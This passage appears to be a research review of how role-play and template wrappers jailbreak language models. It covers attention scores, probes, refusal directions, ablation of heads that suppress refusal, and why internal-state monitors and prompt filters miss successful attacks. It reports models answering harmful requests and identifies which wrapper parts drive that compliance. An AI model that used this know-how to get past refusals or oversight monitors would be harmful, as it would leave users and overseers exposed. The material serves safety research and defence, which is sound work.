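| AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for separating answered from unanswered harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

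Wrapping made the harmful requests more dangerous but lowered their harmfulness scores. Based on the effects that Luo and colleagues report, the average score fell by about 0.22 for harmful requests and rose by about 0.03 for harmless ones. The wrappers therefore made harmful requests score more like harmless ones, rather than lowering every score.

The last row compares harmful requests only with each other. Llama answered 27 of them and failed to answer 73, which gives 1,971 pairs of one answered and one unanswered request. An AUROC of 0.220 means that the answered request had the higher harmfulness score in only about 430 of those pairs, while the unanswered request scored higher in the other 1,540 or so.

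This ranking makes sense if recognising harm leads a model to refuse, because the model is then most likely to answer the harmful requests whose harm it represents most weakly. It seems backwards, though, if the score is meant to warn of successful attacks. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found the same direction for a jailbreak that changes the beginning of the model's response rather than the prompt. The model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and the refused ones tended to have higher harm scores, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 depending on the layer. Reversing the ranking of Luo and colleagues, so that a low score predicts an answer, gives an AUROC of 0.78.

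These results fit part of the attention explanation, because the model is more likely to answer requests that leave less evidence of harm at the end of the prompt. But the results don't show that reduced attention to the request weakened the evidence.

### The amount lost and the amount left

How much a wrapper reduced the score was a poor predictor of whether Llama would answer the request. Of the 95 harmful requests that Llama did not answer when they were plain, 23 received a harmful answer once wrapped. The wrapped prompts for these 23 tended to score lower than those for the other 72, with an AUROC of 0.254. The change in score from plain to wrapped gave an AUROC of 0.421, much closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

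A refusal threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses whenever its harm signal is above 0.5. A wrapper might lower the signal for a blatant request from 0.95 to 0.60, and the model would still refuse. It might lower the signal for a milder request from 0.55 to 0.40, and the model would answer, even though the refused request lost more than twice as much. If refusal works this way, the attention explanation should predict that answered requests have less attention or information left, not that they lost more. Researchers who compare only the size of the drop could then find no difference between answered and refused requests, even if the wrapper's effect on attention caused every answer.

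The ranking was already inverted on plain prompts, so the wrappers did not create the inversion. But the plain-prompt estimate comes from only five answered requests and has a 95% interval of 0.025 to 0.259.

Differences between the wrappers explain part of the result. Two of the five wrappers accounted for 21 of the 27 successes, and the other three produced two each. A wrapper that both lowers scores and succeeds often will produce an inverted ranking even if the score contains no information about individual requests. When Luo and colleagues compared each score with the average for its own wrapper, the inversion weakened but remained, with the AUROC rising from 0.220 to 0.333 (interval 0.236 to 0.444).

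### What the inverted ranking means for a filter

Developers might use a score like this to block suspicious prompts before the model answers. Luo and colleagues calculated the effect of a threshold that blocks about 5% of harmless prompts. The filter would stop 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. Among the attacks that still reach the model, the success rate would be 35% (23 of 65), up from 27% without the filter.

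| Threshold | Failed attacks admitted | Successful attacks admitted | Success rate among admitted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73 | 27 | 27% |
| About 5% of harmless prompts blocked | 42 | 23 | 35% |
| About 10% of harmless prompts blocked | 14 | 19 | 58% |

A stricter threshold blocks more successful attacks, but the number of failed attacks it blocks rises even faster, so the imbalance gets worse. The model would not have answered most of the blocked requests anyway.

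The filter still reduces the number of harmful answers, from 27 to 23 at the looser threshold and to 19 at the stricter one. At the looser threshold, it stops about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as a filter that blocked the same share of harmless prompts at random. The rising percentages apply to a group made up entirely of harmful requests. When Luo and colleagues added an equal number of wrapped harmless requests, the increase at the looser threshold shrank from 8.4 percentage points to 0.7. They estimate that the inverted ranking caused only about a quarter of the successful attacks the filter missed. The filter would have missed just over half of them even without a wrapper, and the general drop in scores under wrapping accounts for the rest.

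### Dilution does not explain the inversion

Wrappers add tokens, which compete with the marker for attention. The system section was always 13 tokens long, but its share of the last token's attention fell from 0.383 for plain prompts to 0.225 for wrapped ones, an attention rate (wrapped divided by plain) of 0.59. A fall in the harmfulness score might therefore reflect only a longer prompt.

Luo and colleagues checked this by dividing the marker's attention by the attention to the whole system section. In terms of the scores $s_{nj}$ that a head gives to each token $j$ from the last position $n$,

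$$
\frac{A_{\text{marker}}}{A_{\text{system}}}
=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{marker}}e^{s_{nj}}}{\sum_{j\in\text{system}}e^{s_{nj}}}.
$$

The wrapper's tokens reduce the marker's attention and the section's attention by the same factor, so dilution cancels out and these tokens do not appear on the right-hand side.

The inversion remained after the correction. The outcome AUROC for a simple average of attention to the marker rose from 0.099 to 0.154 over the 20 heads, and from 0.102 to 0.109 over all 1,024 heads. Retraining the classifier on the corrected readings raised its AUROC from 0.220 to 0.351. This is still below 0.5 by more than chance would explain, but the inversion is considerably weaker, so competition for attention may account for some of the trained score's inversion. Prompt length alone explained only about 4% of the variation in scores.

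This is a stronger control for dilution than those in most attention studies, but it deals only with attention to the system section. Luo and colleagues did not measure the share of attention that went to the request, so it is unknown whether that share rose or fell, or whether it differed between answered and unanswered requests.

They did show that the inversion is not specific to their marker, since four other internal scores also ranked the successful attacks below the failed ones, with outcome AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248. One of these scores required no insertion into the prompt, and another compared the model's early leaning towards words of refusal and words of agreement. When they sampled each answer five times instead of once, the main score's outcome AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252, depending on how they defined success.

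The result is less consistent in other models. Mistral-7B already gave harmful answers to 68 of the 100 plain requests, and wrapping changed 14 from failure to success and 12 in the opposite direction. Scores from Llama and from Mistral itself both ranked its outcomes at close to chance. The ranking for Qwen2.5-7B was strongly inverted, but the model answered only ten wrapped requests. When Luo and colleagues tried seven other attack methods on Llama, every ranking was either inverted or close to chance.

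The labels are uncertain too, because automated judges supplied all of them and no person checked a sample. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, gave the same label to only 14 of the 27 answers that Llama Guard had labeled harmful, but the outcome AUROC stayed at 0.220 with these stricter labels. The inversion on Llama therefore does not seem to depend on the judge, although 27 successes are too few to estimate its size precisely (the 95% interval around 0.220 runs from 0.109 to 0.343).

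### Why totals can miss what a trained classifier finds

The attention readings contained much more information about outcomes than the harmfulness score used. Luo and colleagues trained another classifier on the same readings to predict whether the model had given a harmful answer. On wrapped harmful requests not seen in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.930, compared with about 0.5 when the labels were shuffled. A baseline that used only each wrapper's success rate scored 0.156 lower, so the classifier had learned something about individual requests as well as about wrappers. That last conclusion depends on Llama Guard's labels. With Qwen3-14B's labels, the AUROC fell to 0.883, and there were too few successes to separate information about requests from information about wrappers.

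Attention can predict outcomes well here even though Gautam and colleagues found that it did not separate them at all, because an average over heads can hide differences in individual heads. Suppose that in every answered request, head A places 30% of its attention on some part of the prompt and head B places 10% there, and that in every refused request the percentages are reversed. The average over the two heads is 20% in both cases, so a researcher who plots averages will see no difference, but a classifier that uses each head's percentage separately can tell the outcomes apart every time.

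Luo and colleagues' readings vary widely between attention heads. In the first 11 layers, the average head predicted neither harmful intent nor the outcome better than chance. In later layers, the average head detected intent but ranked successful attacks below failed ones. However, 22 heads ranked successful attacks above failed ones, even after a strict correction for the number of heads tested. About five would be expected if outcomes simply followed the overall score.

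Across all 1,024 heads, the better a head was at detecting intent, the worse it tended to be at ranking outcomes, with a correlation of −0.85. Luo and colleagues are cautious about taking this as evidence that separate groups of heads deal with harm and with the decision to answer. In a simulation where the outcome depended only on the overall score, the average correlation was −0.71, so most of the pattern would arise without such a division.

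The two studies also measured attention between different pairs of tokens. A classifier trained to predict the outcome from Gautam and colleagues' measurements might also have succeeded, or those measurements might contain no information about the outcome. Neither study compared how much attention the last token gave to the request when the model answered and when it refused under the same wrapper, so the attention explanation's main prediction has not been tested directly.

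Both studies are compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that attention falls as an attack develops. When the wrapper is fixed, much the same text draws attention away from every request, and the remaining differences between requests may be too small, or in too few heads, to show up in a total. Attention could help to explain why one wrapper works better than another, but be a poor predictor of which requests a given wrapper will succeed with.

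Other experiments show that recognising an attack and predicting its outcome require different information. Wen and colleagues found that a linear probe could distinguish prompts with an injection from ordinary ones at least 80% of the time at every layer of Qwen3-4B. However, replacing the state at the last prompt token had little effect on whether the model obeyed the injection until layer 19, where the effect began to rise sharply. Kwon found that a probe trained on the model's decision reached about 0.85 on the same 70 requests, compared with at most 0.72 for the harm score.

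A classifier trained on outcomes may also depend heavily on the attacks in its training data. Luo and colleagues' classifier still scored 0.875 on a wrapper left out of training, but all five wrappers were fixed templates applied to the same requests. On WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of jailbreak prompts, the same method scored only 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a simple classifier based on the prompt's words.

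In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) found an even sharper drop across a wider range of attacks. They collected 10,800 attempts that used 35 methods and trained probes on the internal state at the last prompt token to predict which would succeed. For three of five models, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on attack methods seen in training. Accuracy on a method left out of training was often worse than chance. Accuracy below chance means that the pattern a probe had learned to associate with success more often accompanied failure when the new method was used. Unless these probes missed a feature that the methods share, no single internal pattern, in attention or elsewhere, accounts for the success of all jailbreaks.

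## Does the model still recognise the harm inside a wrapper?

In Llama-3.1-8B, the wrapped requests that draw harmful answers tend to have low harm scores at the end of the prompt. A low score could mean that the wrapper makes the request look harmless to the model, so it doesn't refuse, or that the model recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. A monitor that reads the model's internal states could catch a wrapped request before the model answers it, but only if the model still recognises the harm.

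The attention explanation falls between the two, since the model would represent the harm at the request's tokens but largely lose that information by the end of the prompt. A researcher who looked only at the end would conclude that the model had missed the harm, while one who looked only at the request would conclude that it had recognised the harm and answered anyway.

### Evidence that a wrapped request looks harmless

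Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 352 harmful questions with 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models: Vicuna-7B and 13B, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B. Many of the jailbreaks were wrappers in ordinary language, but others used disguised spellings or machine-optimised suffixes. To find a harmfulness direction, the team compared the model's state on the harmful questions with its state on harmless versions that ChatGPT had written using most of the same words, in both cases at the token that marks the end of the instruction. They could then measure how closely the model's state at any token lined up with this direction.

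For a plain harmful question, the match was weak at first, rose steeply towards the end of the question and stayed high as the model began to refuse. Under successful jailbreaks, the match at the end of the instruction was clearly lower in most of the models. The drop was largest in Vicuna-13B and much smaller in MPT-7B. In Qwen1.5-14B, one persona prompt lowered the match comparatively little, yet drew harmful answers to 97% of the questions.

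The size of the drop poorly predicted how well a jailbreak worked. The two types with the largest drops both mix the request with unrelated writing tasks, and one of them succeeded on only 33% of questions in Vicuna-13B. Three of the four tasks in that type's prompt are harmless, so a state that summarises the whole prompt would look less harmful even if the model had fully registered the harmful one. Ball and colleagues also took these measurements only on jailbreaks that had succeeded. Without measurements on wrapped requests that the model refused, we cannot tell whether the drop is associated with success or just with the wrapper.

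In a later version of the paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) asked how much of the similarity between jailbreaks comes from a loss of harmfulness. For each type of jailbreak, they computed the average change it makes to the model's state, called a *jailbreak vector*. These vectors pointed in similar directions even for jailbreaks that were worded very differently, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). In all four models except MPT-7B, they also pointed away from harmfulness.

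The vectors also affect behaviour. Ball and colleagues took successful jailbreaks of all types and subtracted one type's vector while the model processed them. Whichever vector they subtracted, at most 14% of the attacks still worked on average, compared with 57% to 71% for random vectors of the same size. But removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors left them almost as similar to one another as before, so lower harmfulness is only a small part of what the jailbreaks share.

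*JailbreakLens* (He et al., 2024), a preprint later published as *JailbreakScope*, supports the first view more firmly. He and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones, using 400 samples from AdvBench and from safe counterparts written by GPT-4, such as how to protect personal information instead of how to steal it. They held back 30% for testing. They used three kinds of probe so that a result would not depend on one method, and all three read the model's state at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-2-7B, the probes' accuracy approached 99% from about layer 10 onwards.

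The team then applied the probes to seven jailbreak methods on five models: two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, plus Llama-3-8B. The probes classified most of the jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. This is weak evidence that the jailbreaks deceived the models, because the probes reached their full accuracy only at about the tenth layer. The later layers are more informative, and the results there differed by method. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified prompts that nested the request in a fictional scene, a template task or a code-completion exercise as safe in every layer. In the final layers, they classified prompts as harmful if an evolutionary search had produced them or one language model had reworded them to get past another.

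What the probes detect is less certain than their accuracy suggests. He and colleagues translated each probe's direction into the words it makes more likely. For two of the three probes, the safe side gave words such as "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful side gave "cannot" and, for one of them, "Sorry". They take this to confirm that the directions represent safety, but the words fit at least as well if the directions represent how the model is about to begin its reply. The state at the last token has to determine the first word of the answer, and the training data had the same ambiguity that Arditi and colleagues acknowledged in theirs.

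A similar problem affects another of their results. The probe's safety score for a jailbreak correlated with activity in a few components that promote words of agreement or refusal, with coefficients between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the model. But He and colleagues chose those components using words they had derived from the probe's direction, so the two measurements were likely to agree to some extent.

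Some apparent cases of intact recognition are also ones where the model briefly acted on the harm, opening with a refusal before giving the harmful answer. He et al. found that the probe scored these prompts as more harmful than prompts the model answered directly, even when the refusal and agreement components had shifted by the same amount. This failure happens after the answer has begun, so measurements taken at the end of the prompt can't explain it.

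### Evidence that the model registers the harm and answers anyway

Ball and colleagues mention an early finding that supports the second view. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that a Vicuna model could still tell harmful instructions from harmless ones under two kinds of effective jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They read the model's state separately at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens after the instruction.

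They then looked at cases where a model wrongly accepts a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of the harmful instructions it accepted were closer to those of other harmful instructions. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those of the harmless instructions it accepted. Wrongly refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. The representation at the end of the instruction therefore reflected whether the request was harmful, while the one at the end of the prompt reflected whether the model was about to accept or refuse it.

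One position gives a harmfulness direction and the other gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one to the model's states makes it refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from the refusals alone that the directions represent different things.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the model would use different words to report harm and to refuse. After the instruction, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. The model answered "No" for a request about making a cake. Pushing its states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, pushing backwards along the harmfulness direction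 changed "Certainly" to "No".

The switch to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence in this result. A direction that only made refusals more likely would have pushed the model towards "No", so the harmfulness direction must affect something closer to a judgment. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a way of refusing. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" for the harmful request as well, where the correct answer was "Certainly". In a reply to a comment on their LessWrong post, Zhao and colleagues accept that a model steered towards refusal gives mixed outputs and may ignore the question and decline to answer.

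They then used the two positions to study three kinds of jailbreak: machine-optimised suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. They scored each prompt by whether its state lay nearer to the harmful or harmless group at the first position, and nearer to the refused or accepted group at the second. Jailbreak prompts had negative refusal scores overall, meaning they resembled prompts the model accepts, but some still had high harmfulness scores.

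The clearest figures are for persuasion prompts, which usually reword the request to argue for it and so are only partly comparable to wrappers. A classifier based on Qwen2's internal harmfulness state correctly identified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate guardrail that reads the text, identified 17.8%. In that 75% of cases, the model gave a harmful answer even though its internal state still marked the prompt as harmful.

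Fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness state barely changed in models that an attacker had trained to accept harmful instructions. A model can evidently stop refusing harmful requests while still distinguishing them from harmless ones, the distinction on which refusal normally depends.

Role-play offers more direct evidence, because some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues, which found that models playing a role sometimes acknowledged the safety risk in their reasoning and then gave the harmful answer. This suggests that the role did not hide the harm in those cases. However, the acknowledgement comes after the model has read the prompt, so the model may have registered the risk only while working through the task. Written reasoning is also an imperfect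 guide to what determines an answer. A model can mention a risk because it was trained to, without the mention affecting what it does next.

### A late drop in models that reason first

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which lets researchers follow an internal signal over hundreds of tokens. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) did this with a linear probe that estimates how likely the model is to refuse. They trained the probe on 256 examples, with refusals from AdvBench and ordinary answers from UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. It was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

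In models with poor safety records, the refusal score rose gradually, levelled off at a high value and then dropped abruptly over the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, just before the answer. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Before the drop, these models scored about as high as well-behaved models from the same families. Models that performed well on safety tests, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no drop there, and in some cases the score rose.

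The high plateau is evidence that the model recognises the harm, whether or not it was ever close to refusing. Yin and colleagues describe the plateau roughly as an intention to refuse that the model abandons at the last moment. But all the refusals in the probe's training data were responses to harmful requests, and all the ordinary answers came from harmless conversations, so the probe may have learned to detect a harmful topic instead of a coming refusal. If so, the model registers the harm throughout its reasoning and may never have been close to refusing.

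Two findings count against the idea that the drop occurs simply because the closing tokens look unlike ordinary text to the probe. The drop does not appear in safer models given similar closing tokens, and it changes with the amount of reasoning. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the drop shrank and the model refused more often.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to attention heads. At the position where the score falls, they used the probe to measure whether each head's output, taken by itself, pushed towards refusal or away from it. Most heads had little effect, but a few in the deeper layers, which they call *refusal suppression heads*, pushed strongly away. Ablating 3% of heads, chosen this way, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Before ablation, two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to about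 31% and 32% of the plain requests in JailbreakBench.

This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the attention explanation, in which the final tokens receive too little information about the harm. Ablation removes information, so if that were the problem, removing a few more heads should not have restored refusal. The result suggests that enough of the signal was reaching the final tokens and that other heads were counteracting it. Attention could still play a part, since those heads may counteract the signal by attending to something in particular, such as the reasoning text. In that case, the cause would be the information those heads add, not a lack of attention to the request.

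Yin and colleagues caution that ablating heads that serve several purposes can damage unrelated abilities, that models often compensate for missing components, and that removing too many heads can make the output collapse. The experiments also included many plain harmful requests, on which these models already failed, so the drop is not specific to wrappers. It does show one way a model can recognise harm but fail to refuse, and wrappers might produce the same failure.

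### How the position of the reading decides the answer

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because they measured at different token positions but used the word "harmfulness" for all the readings. The table arranges the results by position.

| Position | Study and what it measured | Result under successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| The request's own tokens | Chowdhury and colleagues: difference between harmful and benign requests | Stays strong in role-play |
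| Last token of the user's instruction | Zhao and colleagues: harmfulness | Stays high for some jailbreaks |
| Last token of the user's instruction | Chua and colleagues: harmfulness | High for personas, low for rewording and code |
| Token marking the end of the instruction | Ball and colleagues: harmfulness | Lower in most models |
| Template token after the instruction | Chua and colleagues: refusal | Low for personas and code, high for rewording |
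| Last token of the prompt | Zhao and colleagues: refusal | Low overall |
| Last token of the prompt | He and colleagues: harmfulness | Low for nested tasks and code, high for rewording |

Two studies of the same rewording method produced matching measurements, although their conclusions seem to conflict. He and colleagues found that reworded prompts still looked harmful in the final layers, which sounds as if the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. Chua and colleagues reported suppressed harmfulness, which sounds as if the model misses the harm. But He and colleagues took their reading at the end of the prompt, where Chua and colleagues measured refusal. Both teams found a high value at that position, which one called harmfulness and the other called refusal. The models and layers were not the same, so the match may be partly luck, but the conflicting conclusions don't mean that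 either team made a mistake.

The drop that Ball and colleagues found can be reinterpreted in the same way. They measured harmfulness at the tag that closes the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found activity tied to the decision to refuse. A successful jailbreak has by definition lowered refusal, so the second view also predicts a lower reading there. Ball and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The pattern was similar, but the drops were smaller in every model except MPT-7B. The smaller drops would make sense if part of the original drop was a drop in refusal.

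The choice of layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and separated only in the late layers, becoming nearly perpendicular by layer 27. Ball and colleagues took their readings from the middle layer of each model. If the two directions are also similar in the middle layers of Vicuna and Qwen, those readings may not distinguish a loss of harmfulness from a loss of refusal at any position in the prompt.

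Probing the model at the request's own tokens can make recognition look more robust than it is. A wrapper made up entirely of closing rules comes after the request and can't alter the states there, so the probe would show perfect recognition however effective the wrapper was. Only the part of a wrapper that comes before the request tests this kind of recognition.

Probing at the last token of the user's message also makes plain and wrapped prompts hard to compare. That token is part of the request in a plain prompt, but in a wrapped prompt with closing rules it is part of the wrapper and has to gather information about the request through attention, as the template tokens do. The probe then measures local recognition in the plain prompt and transmitted information in the wrapped one. A lower score in the wrapped prompt could come from dilution, redirection or a real change in how the model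 interprets the request.

This dependence on position fits the finding of Chowdhury and colleagues that in role-play the difference between harmful and benign requests stays strong at the request and weakens at the assistant-start tokens. Recognition could still return later. Chua and colleagues looked for harmfulness in the first 32 tokens of the model's answer and found a strong signal for personas and reworded prompts, and a weaker one for requests disguised as code. But by then the model is processing its own harmful text, which is easier to recognise as harmful than a disguised request. They also plotted each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, which made them more likely to find a signal somewhere. The result is useful for a monitor that watches the answer, but it is weak evidence of what the model had recognised when it started to write.

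### Why a probe can fail on wrapped requests

Suppose a researcher reads the right token in the right layer and the probe still labels the wrapped request as safe. The model may have kept all the information about the harm even so. A linear probe gives a state $\mathbf{h}$ the score

$$
s(\mathbf{h})=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}+b
$$

and labels it harmful if the score is above zero. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ come from plain prompts. If a wrapper adds the same vector $\mathbf{d}$ to the state of any request placed inside it, every score changes by $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{d}$, whatever the request asks for.

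If plain harmful requests score 3 and plain harmless ones −3, and the wrapper lowers every score by 5, then wrapped harmful requests score −2 and wrapped harmless ones −8. The gap between the two groups is still 6, and moving the threshold to −5 would separate them perfectly. But the probe labels all the wrapped requests safe at its original threshold, so someone who tested only the harmful ones would conclude that the model no longer recognised the harm.

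One can just as easily make the opposite error and conclude that the model still recognises the harm in a request when it is only responding to the persona. A persona that talks about crime or breaking rules may raise the probe's score for any request placed inside it, even one for a bread recipe. This may partly explain the high harmfulness that Chua and colleagues found for persona prompts, since they compared those prompts with benign ones that had no persona.

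Both errors disappear if researchers put harmless requests in the same wrapper. The shared shift then cancels,

$$
(\mathbf{h}_{\text{harmful}}+\mathbf{d})-(\mathbf{h}_{\text{harmless}}+\mathbf{d})=\mathbf{h}_{\text{harmful}}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{harmless}},
$$

and what remains is the model's distinction between the two requests. Chowdhury and colleagues use this comparison. The main harmfulness results of Ball and colleagues and of He and colleagues rest on wrapped harmful prompts set against plain ones, so they can't separate a loss of recognition from a shift that affects everything in the wrapper.

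The shift is only part of the effect of wrapping, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. When Luo and colleagues wrapped harmless requests too, their score still separated harmful and harmless requests less well than it had before wrapping, though the model was far from treating the two alike.

A wrapper may also change the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. The two groups could be as far apart as before, but along an axis that the old probe does not measure. Moving the threshold would not help in that case. Researchers would have to train a new probe on wrapped harmful and harmless requests and test it on wrappers left out of training, so that it could not succeed by memorising wrappers.

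Even a successful probe would not show whether the model uses the information that a request is harmful when it refuses. A wrapper keeps the request readable, so that information is bound to be somewhere in the model's states, and a flexible enough probe will find it. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the states and see whether the answer changes. The "Certainly" test did this for plain instructions. The equivalent test for a wrapped prompt would be to restore the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt and see whether the model refuses.

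## Which parts of a role-play prompt reverse a refusal, and where in the model?

Chowdhury and colleagues changed a model's internal states while it read a role-play prompt and checked whether it refused again. They also separated their wrappers into parts to see which ones turned a refusal into an answer. The first version of their paper appeared in August 2026, and a revision in October added a fourth model and experiments on individual attention heads.

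They started with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another standard collection, and wrote a closely matched benign version of each. A request to forge a passport could be paired with one about renewing a passport. Each pair yields four prompts, because each request appears once on its own and once inside a wrapper that the pair shares. They wrote four wrappers in ordinary prose. GPT-5.1 labelled the responses as refusals, harmful compliance or something else, with a rule-based classifier as a fallback.

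The table shows how often each model refused the harmful requests. The wrapped figures are averages over the four wrappers.

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, wrapped | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

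Refusal thus fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% for plain prompts to between 0% and 10.4% for wrapped ones. In part of the data, only the plain prompts came with a system message (standing instructions placed before the user's turn), which could account for some of the fall. A later experiment treated the system message the same way throughout, and average refusal in the first three models still dropped from 78.0% to 4.4%. Gemma refused 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests in the first experiment but 98.8% in the later one, so the refusal rate for plain prompts depends heavily on the sample, the set-up or the labelling.

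### A difference that shrinks before the answer

To see what the wrappers changed inside the models, the team measured how much of the difference between harmful and benign requests survived wrapping. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the average state for plain harmful requests minus the average for their plain benign counterparts, and let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the same difference when both are inside the wrapper. The score is

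$$
\rho=\frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^{2}} .
$$

A score of 1 means the plain difference survives in full, and 0 means nothing is left along its direction. Chowdhury and colleagues compute the score at the request's own tokens, calling it *harmfulness retention*, and at the assistant-start tokens, calling it *refusal transfer*.

Suppose a state has only two numbers. At the assistant-start tokens, plain harmful requests average (5, 1) and plain benign ones (1, 1), so $\mathbf{r}$ = (4, 0). Inside the wrapper the averages are (3, 4) and (2, 2), so $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ = (1, 2). The score is (1 × 4 + 2 × 0)/16 = 0.25. The wrapper has left a quarter of the original difference and added a difference in another direction, which the score doesn't measure. Any shift that the wrapper causes equally in both kinds of request cancels out.

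The next table compares requests that a model refused only when plain with requests that it refused both plain and wrapped. It gives the range across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 on AdvBench, after averaging over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| | Request tokens | Assistant-start tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal reversed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Refusal kept | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

The two groups look alike at the request tokens. At the assistant-start tokens, the difference between harmful and benign requests has shrunk in both groups, but more where the wrapper worked. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern *safety-relay attenuation*, where the "relay" is the link between representing harm and using that information to refuse. Qwen3 scored 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the assistant-start tokens, but the two groups can't be compared for Qwen3 because it refused no wrapped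 requests.

The gap appears within all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper that have requests in both groups, so it is not a by-product of some wrappers being more effective than others. Some combinations contain only a handful of refused requests, but the gap remained when the researchers required at least 20 and used one common $\mathbf{r}$, estimated from separate requests.

Still, no fixed score separates refusals from answers. On AdvBench, the requests that Llama kept refusing under one wrapper averaged 0.15, while those it stopped refusing under another averaged 0.26. The wrapper must therefore either shift the score at which the model refuses or affect the outcome in some way that the score does not measure.

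Two features of the design make the contrast between positions look more informative than it is. First, a closing block cannot alter the states at the request's tokens, so part of the high score there follows from the architecture, as the researchers acknowledge. Second, the model was about to refuse the plain harmful requests and answer the plain benign ones, so $\mathbf{r}$ at the assistant-start tokens includes that difference in upcoming response. The difference should shrink when a wrapper leads the model to answer both requests, whatever the cause. The low score does show that the reversal has largely happened before the model writes its first word.

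The change is mostly a loss of size. In the four models on AdvBench, the difference fell to between 17% and 29% of its plain length at the assistant-start tokens, but kept 88% to 99% at the request. Its direction also changed, but while the difference was shorter for reversed refusals than for kept ones in all 20 combinations, it was less aligned with its original direction in only 13. The attention explanation predicts this shrinking, because a head that puts less weight on the request copies a smaller amount of the same content. However, any other process that weakens the refusal signal would also shrink the difference.

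The pattern extends beyond the main set of models and wrappers. Llama-3.1-70B was harder to jailbreak, with harmful compliance rising from 2.5% to 34.2% under one wrapper. But for the requests it stopped refusing, the score averaged across all layers was again high at the request (0.74) and low at the assistant-start tokens (0.07). When Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning first, it still gave harmful answers to about nine in ten wrapped requests, and its score was already low before the reasoning began. Three models also showed the pattern under software-generated role-play prompts.

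### Parts that do little alone

Chowdhury and colleagues independently included or omitted the persona, the scenario and the closing block, which gave eight versions of each prompt, from the request alone to the full wrapper. They ran all eight on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, each with a benign counterpart. The table gives the average harmful compliance in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 for six of these versions.

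| Text around the request | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.6% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Closing block | 26.4% |
| Scenario and closing block | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

Alone, the scenario raised compliance by 5.4 percentage points and the closing block by 12.5. If these effects simply added up, the two parts together would bring compliance to 31.8%, but the measured figure is 65.8%. Adding percentage points can mislead, because a part may have more room to raise a middling rate than a low one. Adding the effects in log-odds, which allows for this, predicts about 35%, still far below the measured figure.

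The persona also has a larger effect when combined with other parts. Persona and scenario together reached 50.5%, compared with the 23.0% expected from their separate effects. But once a persona was present, the scenario and the closing block no longer strengthened each other. Across all four models, the extra effect of combining them was 35.0 points without a persona and −9.2 points with one. The parts seem partly interchangeable, so the third adds less once two are in place.

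This need not mean that the parts interact inside the model. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 0.5, and a plain harmful request produces a signal of 1.0. If a scenario and a closing block each subtract 0.3, either one alone leaves the signal at 0.7 and the model refuses, but both together leave it at 0.4 and the model answers. Their effects on the signal add up, but neither part alone changes the answer, so a study that tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither has an effect.

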